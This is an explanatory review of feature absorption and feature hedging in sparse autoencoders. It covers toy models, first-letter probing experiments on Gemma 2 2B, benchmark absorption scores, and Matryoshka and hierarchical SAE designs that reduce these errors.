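When a document's words could fit more than one topic in a topic tree, their assignment depends on the model's priors. An SAE has no such priors, but its sparsity penalty can similarly favor a specific latent over a general one. The result is feature absorption, as when a "short" latent takes over the "starts with S" direction in an example from Chanin and colleagues. In the first version of their paper, from 2024, they showed absorption in a language model and named the sparsity penalty as the likely cause. They later added toy models and a proof.

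### Four features with a known answer

Chanin and colleagues chose the features in the toy model themselves, so they knew what a correct SAE would contain. The four features are directions of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space, all at right angles to one another. Feature 0 is present in 25 per cent of the inputs, and features 1, 2 and 3 in 5 per cent each. Each input is the sum of the directions of the features present in it. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million such inputs, using the basic loss with a penalty on the summed strengths of the latents (the L1 penalty).

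When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four, with one latent for each. The researchers then allowed feature 1 to occur only with feature 0, keeping its overall rate at 5 per cent, so that it was present in a fifth of the cases where feature 0 occurred. The SAE still recovered features 2 and 3 cleanly, but not features 0 and 1. The general latent's decoder direction was still exactly that of feature 0, but the latent fired only when feature 0 was present without feature 1. The specific latent fired on feature 1 and added the directions of both features to the reconstruction.

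Absorption happens because it reduces the number of active latents. Whenever the specific feature c is present, the general feature p is too, so the input contains p + c. An SAE with separate decoder directions for p and c needs two latents for this input, each with a strength of 1. An SAE with the directions p and p + c needs only one. SAEs normally keep decoder directions at length 1, and p + c has length √2, so that latent fires with a strength of about 1.41. The table leaves out features 2 and 3, which add the same amount to the sparsity penalty in both cases.

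| Input | Share of inputs | Separate: latents firing | Separate: summed strength | Absorbed: latents firing | Absorbed: summed strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p alone | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p + c | 0.05 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| neither | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Both versions reconstruct every input without error, so their reconstruction loss is the same. Training moves towards the absorbed version because it has a lower L0 and a lower L1 penalty.

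The proof by Chanin and colleagues covers the cases in between. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much of p has moved into the specific latent. The specific latent's decoder direction is c + δp, and the general latent's encoder is p − δc. On the input p + c, the general latent then fires with strength 1 − δ and the specific latent with strength 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ) · p + 1 · (c + δp) = p + c

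which is exact for every δ. If p₁₁ is the share of inputs with both features and p₁₀ the share with p alone, the average summed strength is p₁₁ · (2 − δ) + p₁₀. It falls steadily as δ rises, as long as c occurs at all.

The proof doesn't keep the decoder directions at length 1. If they are rescaled to length 1, the summed strength on p + c is √(1 + δ²) + 1 − δ, which also falls as δ rises to 1, so the conclusion still holds.

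| δ | General latent on p + c | Summed strength, as in the proof | Summed strength, directions of length 1 | Latents firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.62 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

The L1 penalty thus falls with every small step towards absorption, whereas the number of firing latents drops only at the last step. Absorption can be partial, as in the two-branch topic tree, where a child topic could take in any fraction ε of the root topic without changing the fit.

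The general latent survives in the toy model because p often occurs without c. If an SAE had a specific latent for every kind of input that contains p, the general latent would not be needed. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) describes this outcome as feature splitting. For example, separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks may replace a latent for punctuation marks, leaving the general direction only as a part of each of their decoder directions. In absorption, the general latent remains but does not fire on some inputs that contain p.

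### Less tidy features

Features in a real model vary in strength, so Chanin and colleagues let the strength of feature 0 vary around 1. When both features had a strength of 1, the specific latent fired at 1.27 and the general latent at 0.22. When feature 0 dropped to 0.90, the general latent fired at 0.12, and at 0.75 it did not fire. The specific latent therefore always adds about 0.78 of the general direction, and the general latent supplies whatever is missing. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. When both features are at 1, the strengths of the two latents sum to 1.49, well below the 2 needed if each feature had its own latent.

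In another variant, feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5 per cent of its appearances, and absorption became weaker but didn't disappear. When both features were present, the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1, and the specific latent's decoder contained about 0.3 of the general direction. The SAE therefore wrongly adds some of feature 0 to inputs that contain only feature 1. By direct calculation, the squared error on such an input is about 0.1, while the summed activation on each input with both features falls from 2 to 1.72. Inputs with both features are 19 times as common, so a strong enough sparsity penalty makes the total loss lower with absorption than without it. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a post on the same experiments, also reports that the effect depends on the strength of the penalty when the features don't always occur together.

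Absorption also occurs without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues trained a batch TopK SAE on 12 features, limiting it to an average of two active latents per input. Feature 0 was present in 40 per cent of inputs, feature 1 in 60 per cent of those, and each of the other ten in 15 per cent of all inputs. An average input therefore had 2.14 features, too many for the SAE to represent each with a separate latent. Absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is just within the limit. The result shows that a tight limit can cause absorption, but not what would happen with a limit of three.

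The absorbed solution needs an encoder that differs from the decoder, because the general latent must not fire on inputs with c but must still add exactly p when it does fire. Tying the two, so that each latent uses one direction for both, should therefore prevent absorption. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up post, reports that tied SAEs seemed to solve the problem in the toy model, but tied SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B still showed absorption or something similar. In toy settings, tying failed when the SAE had fewer latents than features, which is probably the normal situation in a language model.

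### First letters as a test

Nobody has a list of a real language model's features, so Chanin and colleagues needed a general property that they could check for every input. They chose the first letter of a word, which doesn't depend on context. The word "short", for example, always starts with S. Their prompts contain examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and end with a new word whose first letter the model must supply. Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, did this well for tokens of all lengths, although it was much worse at spelling out long tokens in full.

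Chanin and colleagues took most of their SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma models. They used all the ones with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer of the model reads and adds to. They also trained their own SAEs on the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

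At each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe for every letter on the activations at the word's position. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies the activation by a learned direction and, for the letter S, predicts "starts with S" if the result is high enough. Unlike an SAE, it is trained on labelled examples, and the researchers tested it on the 20 per cent of tokens they had held back. The probe's accuracy shows how much information about the letter is available at that layer, and its direction serves as an estimate of the "starts with S" feature.

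For each letter, Chanin and colleagues then picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. Usually one latent, or at most a few, stood out clearly. They compared the latents with the probes on precision (the share of tokens where a latent fires that have the letter), recall (the share of tokens with the letter where it fires) and F1, which combines the two. No SAE matched the probe. Latents from SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, and latents from SAEs with a high L0 tended to have the opposite. Averaged over the alphabet, F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

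### The "starts with S" latent and the word "short"

Low recall could have many causes, so Chanin and colleagues looked closely at one latent. Latent 6510, in a layer 3 Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. In a prompt with a series of S words, it fires on all of them except "short". The probe classifies "short" correctly, and the model can name its first letter.

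Another latent, 1085, fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT". Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe direction (1 means identical directions and 0 means right angles), about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other words, so it adds about the same amount of the S direction. In the toy model, the absorbing latent was an equal mixture of the two features, with a cosine similarity of about 0.71 to the general one. Here the S direction is a small part of a latent that mostly represents other things about the word, so a reader inspecting its decoder could easily overlook it.

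Because similar directions don't prove that the model uses the latent to find the letter, the researchers set each latent to zero in turn and measured how much the model's score for S fell relative to the average score of the other letters. Setting latent 1085 to zero lowered this relative score by more than 6, while doing the same to any other latent lowered it by much less than 0.5. When they removed the S direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared. This is strong evidence that the S component of the "short" latent supplies the letter for this word.

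### Why the exceptions are hard to see

Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly. For latent 6510, these would all contain words that start with S, and its decoder direction also matches the probe. Both checks concern only inputs on which the latent fires, so they leave out "short", and nothing in the other examples suggests that the latent fails to fire on it.

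The exceptions also don't follow from the meaning of the general feature, because they depend on which other latents the SAE has learned. Those vary with the SAE's size, sparsity penalty and training text. Without a latent for "short", there would be no reason for the S latent to miss that word. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent that fires on 95 per cent of the words that start with S and misses an arbitrary 5 per cent.

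Anyone can find the words that a first-letter latent misses by checking the vocabulary, but no such list exists for most features that researchers care about. Chanin and colleagues mention bias and deceptive behaviour as cases where a user would need a latent to fire every time the feature is present. They suggest that a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder could be a warning sign of absorption, since the toy model's general latent has a negative component of c in its encoder and none in its decoder, but such mismatches can have other causes.

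The same unevenness appeared when Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer. They turned off the latent for a word's first letter and turned on the latent for a different, randomly chosen letter. This often worked with the best SAEs, which were in layers 7 to 9, but the answer switched completely for some words and didn't change at all for others. SAEs with about 16,000 latents worked better than those with about 65,000. Absorption would explain both results, because the model still represents an absorbed word's first letter when the general latent is off. Chanin and colleagues don't show that absorption caused them.

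### How the absorption rate works

A single example doesn't show how common absorption is, so Chanin and colleagues developed a way to count cases automatically. Their method has to distinguish absorption from a harmless kind of splitting. For instance, one Gemma Scope SAE has a latent for words with a lower-case "l" and another for words with a capital "L". A user can recognise both as L latents and add them together, so a word that only one of them covers shouldn't count as missing.

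For each letter, the procedure collects the main latents by starting with the one that best predicts the letter and adding another if this raises the F1 by more than 0.03. For "L", the second latent raised it by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01. The procedure then looks for words that the probe classifies correctly although all the main latents are inactive. For each of these words, it estimates the effect of removing each remaining latent. A word counts as absorbed if the largest effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and the latent responsible has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe direction.

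The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 words that start with S, the main latents miss 150 of them, and on 60 of those a single other latent clearly takes over. The rate is 6 per cent, because the other 90 misses don't count as absorption.

Chanin and colleagues chose the three thresholds by inspecting examples, but they argue that results are similar for thresholds of 0.01 to 0.05 on the F1 gain, 0 to 0.05 on the cosine similarity and 0.5 to 3.0 on the lead. The cosine similarity threshold is very weak by itself. In the 2,304-dimensional activation space of Gemma 2 2B, about one random direction in nine would have a similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The researchers use this threshold mainly to avoid running unnecessary ablations, and the absorbing latents they found typically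 had similarities between 0.05 and 0.15. The evidence for absorption therefore comes from the ablation, which is also the better test because it measures an effect on the model's answer.

Chanin and colleagues note that the strict rule probably underestimates the absorption rate. It excludes words where two latents share the letter direction and words where the general latent still fires weakly, although the toy model predicts weak firing whenever features vary in strength. The rate also can't be measured beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. Around layer 18, the model copies the letter from the word's position to the answer position, after which removing a latent at the word has no effect.

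### Wider and sparser SAEs

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. They plot the rates but give no overall average. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents or a lower L0. It showed no clear pattern across layers and varied widely from letter to letter. Absorption also occurred in the SAEs they trained themselves for Qwen2 and Llama, whether these used an L1 penalty or a fixed number of firing latents. They trained only a few of these, so their comparison between designs is much less thorough than the one within Gemma Scope.

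Both trends are consistent with absorption reducing the number of firing latents. A wider SAE has room for more single-word latents, and each is another chance to avoid firing a general latent. A lower L0 means a stronger penalty or a smaller budget, so each saving matters more. So no choice of size and sparsity is likely to remove absorption altogether. A small SAE with a high L0 reduces it, but then many specific features have no latent, and the general latents fire on words that don't have the letter.

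Bussmann and colleagues saw the same effect of width in a task that didn't involve spelling. They trained SAEs of several sizes on a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names, including "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the corresponding general latent no longer fired on it. They also repeated the toy experiment with a tree of features in which a child could be present only if its parent was, and the parent latent of a standard SAE again stopped firing when a child was present. The story example is only one latent, but it shows that absorption isn't limited to first letters.

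### The score in SAEBench

SAEBench, the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, turned the absorption rate into a routine test. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000, and scored them on eight measures. Chanin helped to implement the absorption score, which follows a change that the first-letter paper had already proposed. Instead of removing latents, it calculates how much of the probe direction each latent adds:

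contribution of latent l = (f(l) · d(l)) · q / (x · q)

where f(l) is the strength of the latent, d(l) its decoder direction, q the probe direction and x the original activation. This is faster than ablation and works at every layer. It also no longer shows directly that the model uses the absorbing latent.

The new score can count several absorbing latents together and can detect partial absorption. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a variant called the absorption fraction, for cases where the general latent still fires but more weakly. If the S latent and the "short" latent each supplied half of the S direction in "short", the original rate would exclude the word, but the fraction would count it as partly absorbed. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the detailed rules. Up to three latents can count towards partial absorption if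 each has a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 with the probe. Full absorption requires all the main latents to be practically zero and one other latent to supply at least 40 per cent of the probe direction.

On Gemma 2 2B, Karvonen and colleagues confirmed that a higher L0 reduces absorption. Scores worsened with width for every design, though only slightly for the nested Matryoshka SAE. Standard SAEs with an L1 penalty did worse than all the other designs. All the SAEs saw the same amount of training text, so the widest may have been less fully trained, which weakens the comparison of widths. The patterns were substantially different on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the small model's weaker grasp of concepts such as spelling, which the test relies on.

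Few papers print absorption scores, but *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) gives some for Gemma 2 2B. It compares SAEs with skip transcoders, which predict the output of a part of the network from its input instead of reconstructing one activation.

| Layer | SAE | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.3 ± 20.2 | 28.6 ± 13.3 |
| 14 | 33.1 ± 19.4 | 25.0 ± 18.4 |
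| 18 | 26.3 ± 23.7 | 53.3 ± 19.6 |

The scores are presumably percentages. The spreads probably reflect differences between letters, and they are so large that the ranking of the two methods at layers 10 and 14 isn't reliable. The SAEs in this comparison also appear to explain only 17 to 21 per cent of the variance in the activations, so their scores may not be typical of good SAEs. The scores still suggest that absorption affects a large share of words in some SAEs.

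### Replications, and misses that are not absorption

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) repeated the first-letter test on newly trained SAEs. Absorption, averaged over the 26 letters, again grew as the SAEs became wider and sparser. But in standard SAEs with an L0 below about 50, the main latents for a letter fired on only 9 to 70 per cent of its words, and no other latent absorbed the words they missed. These SAEs had no real latent for the letter. Low recall is therefore not enough to diagnose absorption, and a very sparse SAE can have a low absorption rate simply because it doesn't represent the general feature.

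*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* extends the test from first letters to families of concepts, using SAEs for the language model GPT-2. This partly answers the objection that first letters are an unusual kind of general feature in the original experiment. They have little to do with what a word means, so an SAE could treat them differently from a category such as "animal". The letter task is still the standard, however. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes an SAE with a built-in hierarchy, follows the setup of Chanin and colleagues but also requires a latent to reach an F1 of 0.4 before it counts as representing a letter.

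Researchers also disagree about how well a good absorption score reflects the overall quality of an SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audited the SAEBench measures but left out absorption, on the grounds that it is meant to diagnose one specific failure, not measure general quality. Karvonen and colleagues also describe it as diagnostic and warn that their labelled tests cover only a small fraction of an SAE's latents.

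### Are separate latents the correct answer?

In the toy model, separate latents are correct because the researchers put separate features into the data. We don't know whether a language model's features are separate in this way. If every input with c also has p, then a single latent for p + c describes those inputs exactly, with fewer active latents. Calling this a failure assumes that the language model represents p and c separately.

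The first-letter experiments give this assumption some support. A single probe direction works for "short" and the other S words, and removing that direction from the "short" latent removed the latent's effect on the answer. The model therefore seems to use the same direction for all these words, and an SAE that fires one latent for most of them and a different one for "short" hides that regularity. However, the experiments don't show that the rest of the "short" latent is a single feature of the model. It probably combines the word's meaning, its grammar and its other letters.

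Splitting raises the same problem. Chanin and colleagues accept that a single L latent and a pair of latents for capital and lower-case L can both be reasonable, depending on the purpose, because a user can recognise either. They object to absorption mainly because a latent that appears to mean "starts with S" but has hidden exceptions will mislead anyone who uses it as a classifier, even if the SAE as a whole has lost no information. They also suggest that researchers could tolerate absorption and use it to find which features are parents of which.

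Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *HiPACE* that it remains open whether one set of latents is uniquely correct, and they cite work in which separately trained SAEs broke down the same activations inconsistently. They also warn that researchers use "absorption" for different things. In their theory, it means that a family of specific features collapses into one general direction, nearly the reverse of what happens to "short". Scores from the two kinds of study therefore can't be compared directly, even when both concern the same SAE.

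## The opposite error in sparse autoencoders: a general latent takes in specific ones

Absorption can occur when an SAE has one latent for a general feature and another for a specific one. *Feature Hedging*, a later paper that Chanin co-wrote, reports that if the SAE has room for only one of these latents, that latent also takes in part of the other feature. The paper calls this error feature hedging.

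### One latent for two features

The toy model has two features, again directions of length 1 at right angles in a 50-dimensional space, and an SAE with a single latent. The general feature is present in 25 per cent of the inputs, and the specific feature is present in a fifth of those and in no others. A correct latent would match the general direction exactly, but the trained latent also contained the specific direction, at about a quarter of the general one's strength, in both its encoder and its decoder.

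The reconstruction error explains this. Consider a simplified SAE, also from the paper, whose latent uses one direction l of length 1 for both encoding and decoding. It reconstructs an input x as (l · x) · l, which leaves a squared error of ‖x‖² − (l · x)². Suppose 30 per cent of inputs contain only the general feature, 10 per cent contain both features and the rest are empty. The formula then gives these errors:

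| Direction of the latent | Error on general alone | Error on both features | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| General feature only | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| General plus 0.3 of the specific feature | 0.083 | 0.450 | 0.070 |
| Equal parts of both | 0.5 | 0 | 0.150 |

The direction in the middle row is close to the best possible. Squaring penalizes one large error more than several small ones, so a latent that is slightly wrong everywhere has a lower squared error than one that is exactly right on three quarters of the non-empty inputs and misses the specific feature completely on the rest. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because the specific feature occurs only with the general one, so mixing it in doesn't make the latent fire on any more inputs.

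Hedging doesn't require a strict hierarchy. When the specific feature occurred in 20 per cent of inputs with the general feature and 10 per cent of those without it, the latent mixed the two under a weak penalty (a coefficient of 0.001) but not under a strong one (0.1). With the rates reversed, the latent took in a negative amount of the specific feature, and a stronger penalty made no difference. An SAE with two latents recovered both features in both cases, but when the features are strictly hierarchical, a second latent leads to absorption.

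| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Latents available | One for each feature | One for the two features together |
| Cause | Sparsity penalty or limit | Reconstruction error |
| Change in the general latent | Encoder only | Encoder and decoder alike |
| Effect of more latents | Worse | Better |
| Relation between the features | One always implies the other | Any correlation |

### Hedging in language models

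In language models, the researchers had to look for hedging indirectly. They added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and trained it on a further 250 million tokens. They also trained the original SAE on the same tokens without adding latents. If an old latent had mixed in a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent should lose that part. The hedging degree is how much the old latents' decoder directions differ between the two SAEs along the new latents' directions, minus the same measurement along 64 random directions. They used the decoder because absorption leaves the general latent's decoder unchanged.

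They trained SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The hedging degree was much higher at 4,096 latents and below. It fell steeply as the SAEs grew but never reached zero. The layer and the number of firing latents had much less effect than SAE size. SAEs with an L1 penalty hedged less than BatchTopK SAEs, perhaps because the penalty discourages mixing between loosely correlated features, as it did in the toy model.

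The score rises with the number of added latents up to about 250, so the value for 64 is a relative measure of hedging, not the total amount. It also detects mixing only with features that the new latents learn, so it probably misses some hedging.

In one case, the researchers added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192. The new latent fires on links from web pages to CSS files, which control a page's appearance. The old latent that lost the most of the new direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that pages use mainly for linking such files. Pages also use "rel" for other links, so the old latent seems to be a general one that had taken in a specific feature.

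The researchers expect hedging in nearly every SAE trained on a language model, because even very wide SAEs seem to miss some of the model's features, and most features probably correlate with others. The width trend supports this expectation, but they tested only models with up to about two billion parameters.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Narrow SAEs hedge and wide ones absorb. Bussmann and colleagues designed an SAE that is narrow and wide at the same time. They call it a Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian nesting dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and several nested groups, each consisting of the first m latents, must reconstruct the input without the later ones:

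L(x) = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + auxiliary term

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and the auxiliary term keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive. In the Gemma 2 2B experiments, m was 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Each of the first 2,048 latents contributes to all five reconstructions, while each of the last 34,816 contributes only to the largest. The first 2,048 latents reconstruct the input best when they represent features that occur in many inputs, so general features tend to end up there.

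The toy example used for absorption also shows why the general latents keep firing. In that example, 20 per cent of inputs contained only the general feature and 5 per cent contained both features. If the inner group has only the general latent, absorption leaves that group silent on inputs with both features, so it reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. With separate latents, the general latent fires and the error is 1. Absorption therefore adds 0.05 to the average error. It also lowers the summed strengths of the latents by about 0.08 over the two losses, so it reduces the total loss only if the penalty coefficient is above about 0.6. The toy experiments with correlated features used smaller coefficients, 0.001 and 0.1.

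Bussmann and colleagues tested the design with 20 latents on a tree of 20 features. The Matryoshka SAE's parent latents fired whichever of their children were present, and its decoder directions matched the true features apart from slight overlaps. In the model trained on children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a general latent for female words that fired on "Lily" and "Sue", although both names had latents of their own.

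On Gemma 2 2B, they compared the new design with BatchTopK SAEs trained on the same data. The table gives the results for SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, first-letter test | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAEs also did better on tests of whether a few latents isolate a single concept. With five groups, they took about 50 per cent longer to train. Their reconstruction was slightly worse, which Bussmann and colleagues expected because the nested losses rule out a way of saving latents. At higher L0 values, the worse reconstruction had little effect on Gemma's predictions when they replaced its activations with the reconstructions.

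### Hedging in the inner groups

An inner group of a Matryoshka SAE acts like a narrow SAE, and narrower SAEs hedge more. In the toy example above, the inner group has an error of 1 on every input with both features, and it can reduce this error by mixing some of the specific feature into the general latent. *Feature Hedging* concludes that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. Its evidence is a toy model and the trend with width, because it reports hedging degrees only for L1 and BatchTopK SAEs, not for Matryoshka SAEs.

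Hedging adds a positive amount of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, and absorption adds a negative amount. The researchers therefore gave each group's loss a weight, β, to make the two errors cancel.

They tried this on one general feature with three equally common specific ones and an inner group of one latent. With β = 0, the SAE was a standard one and showed absorption. With a very large β, it showed hedging, and at β = 0.25 its latents matched the true features almost exactly. Training started from the correct solution, so the experiment shows that it is nearly stable at the right weight, but not that an SAE would find it from a random start. When the specific features occurred in 2, 20 and 50 per cent of the inputs containing the general one, no single weight worked for all three. The best weight, 0.17, left slight hedging with the most common feature and slight absorption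 with the rarest.

For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used five groups, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and gave each group a fixed fraction of the next larger group's weight. With a fraction of 0.75, which gives the smallest group a weight of about 0.32, the SAE beat both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on feature splitting, probing and one of two concept-removal tests, and absorption stayed low. Higher fractions did better on the other concept-removal test, which should measure the same thing, and the researchers can't fully explain the difference.

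### When one shared direction is cheaper

The hedging experiments limited the number of latents in the SAE. A limit or penalty on firing can also favour a single general latent when several specific features are present together. In a September 2026 preprint, Zhang and colleagues calculate when this happens.

Their model is a family of features such as "fruit", with apple, banana and pear as children. All the children share a direction v of length 1. Child i has the direction v + α · rᵢ, where rᵢ has length 1 and stands at right angles to v and to the other children's r. The number α sets how much each child differs from the shared part. An input with k active children is their sum, k · v + α · Σ rᵢ, and every latent that fires costs λ. The two options compare as follows:

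1. One latent for each child reconstructs the input exactly and costs λk.
2. One latent for v, firing at strength k, leaves out the k distinguishing parts and costs α²k + λ.
3. The shared latent is at least as cheap if α²k + λ ≤ λk, which means λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1).

With α² = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 × 2 / 1 = 1 for two active children and 0.5 × 4 / 3 ≈ 0.67 for four. A penalty of 0.8 lies between the two.

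| Active children | Threshold for λ | Cost of child latents at λ = 0.8 | Cost of shared latent at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

As k grows, the threshold falls towards α². With only one active child, the shared latent never gives a lower loss than the specific one, because it incurs the same penalty λ and leaves a reconstruction error. In the first-letter experiment, a word such as "short" has only one specific latent of this kind, so the threshold doesn't explain that case.

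A third option is to have one latent for v and one for every rᵢ, which keeps the general and specific parts separate. The objective is then λ(k + 1), always λ more than with the child latents, so the solution that Chanin and colleagues treat as correct never minimizes it. Zhang and colleagues show that a dictionary with v and only some of the distinguishing parts can't have a lower objective than both of the first two options.

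The average of all K children in the family, rescaled to length 1, is a better single latent than v. By direct calculation, it leaves an error of α²k(1 − k/K) instead of α²k. In a family of eight with α² = 0.5, this lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.75 for two active children and from 0.67 to 0.33 for four. The average contains a little of every child, so it is a hedged latent.

### Tests of the threshold

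Zhang and colleagues first checked the formula on synthetic inputs, for 30 combinations of family size and α². For each combination, they drew 20,000 inputs and found the sparsity penalty at which the shared latent gave a lower loss on half of those with two or more active children. All 30 values were within about 5 per cent of the prediction. This confirms that the formula also works when k varies between inputs, but the check involved no SAE training, so it doesn't test whether training finds the option with the lower loss. Trained TopK SAEs switched between the two options within one step of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 cases. In the other four, all with 16 children, the SAEs had a shared latent alongside latents for the distinguishing parts.

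The language-model test used Pythia-160M, the smaller of the two models in SAEBench, and public TopK SAEs. The families came from WordNet, a database that sorts nouns into categories. For each family, the researchers estimated the shared direction and the children's directions from the model's activations. They then measured how well the SAE's decoder directions matched the shared direction, and subtracted the average match for the children. A low threshold should favour the shared direction, so the theory predicts a negative rank correlation between a family's threshold and this gap.

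| Layer | Families used to develop the measure | Unseen families |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.681 | −0.605 (75 families) |
| 11 | −0.933 | −0.914 (41 families) |

These correlations control for family size. None of 500 random regroupings of the words gave a correlation as strong as those for unseen families, so the result depends on the real family groupings.

It is less clear that the sparsity penalty explains the pattern. The activations come from single words, so Zhang and colleagues can't count the active children, k. In the threshold estimate for their first test, they use family size K instead. The first set of families had 4 to 10 children, for which K / (K − 1) ranges only from 1.11 to 1.33. With family size held constant, the estimate mostly reflects α², which measures how much the children differ from one another. The correlation may only mean that an SAE represents the shared direction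 relatively well when a family's members are very similar. That agrees with the theory, but other explanations would predict it too.

Zhang and colleagues developed this gap after their preregistered measure failed. That measure was the share of a family's words that had the same strongest latent. They required a correlation of −0.6 or lower and got +0.41. They attributed much of the failure to family size, because in a small family one latent will, by chance, be strongest for a larger share of the words. After they corrected for this, the correlations were close to zero. They then developed the gap on the first set of families and fixed it before testing the unseen ones. They report this openly, and fixing the measure before the test protects against choosing a favourable one afterwards. But the two layers use different estimates of the shared direction, and the estimate used at layer 6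 did no better than random regroupings at layer 11.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that hedging can't explain their results, because the encoder and decoder directions of the latents they checked are closely aligned, with a median cosine similarity of 0.94. This alignment doesn't rule out hedging, which changes both directions in the same way and so would also leave the similarity high.

In a further experiment, adding a family's shared direction to the model's activations raised the model's score for the category name. Adding a child's direction had the same median effect, so the experiment doesn't single out the shared direction. All the tests on SAEs from a language model's activations use Pythia models, and the results on the gap come only from the 160M version and one set of SAEs. Those SAEs also have a fixed limit of 32 firing latents, while the theory assumes a sparsity penalty.

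### Two opposite meanings of "absorption"

Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" to mean that a general latent takes in specific ones, whereas Chanin and colleagues use it to mean that a specific latent takes in the general direction. The child latents in the threshold calculation have the direction v + α · rᵢ, so each also includes the general direction. The alternative to absorption in Zhang and colleagues' paper is therefore close to what Chanin and colleagues call absorption.

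| What happens on an input with "apple" | Chanin and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The fruit latent and an apple latent both fire | Correct | Mixed strategy |
| Only the apple latent fires and supplies the fruit direction | Absorption, if the SAE also has a fruit latent | Child coding |
| Only the fruit latent fires | Hedging, if it has mixed in part of "apple" | Absorption |

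Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption in the first sense because their general latents keep firing. In Zhang and colleagues' theory, the same design lowers the threshold for absorption in the second sense to α², provided that the smallest group learns the shared direction. Zhang and colleagues point out that the two findings don't conflict.

### SAEs with explicit parents and children

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents but doesn't record which specific latent belongs to which general one. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build that link into the network. Their hierarchical SAE, or H-SAE, gives every general latent a small SAE of its own, with 16 or 64 sublatents:

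x̂ = Σⱼ [ zⱼ · dⱼ + Uⱼ · SAEⱼ(Pⱼ · x) ]

The sum covers the 32 general latents that fire most strongly. Each adds its decoder direction dⱼ at strength zⱼ. The matrix Pⱼ then reduces the input to four or eight numbers, the small SAE activates one sublatent, and Uⱼ maps the result back to full size. In one example, a latent for marriage has sublatents for divorce, engagement and the word "marriage". A sublatent can't stop its own parent from firing, because it runs only when the parent fires, but another general latent still can.

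Muchane and colleagues trained these H-SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with standard TopK SAEs. The H-SAEs had lower absorption on the first-letter test, and their absorption rose more slowly with width. They also reconstructed the activations better, as expected from the extra sublatents. When the researchers translated sentences between languages, the strongest general latents changed less than in the standard SAEs, which suggests less duplication.

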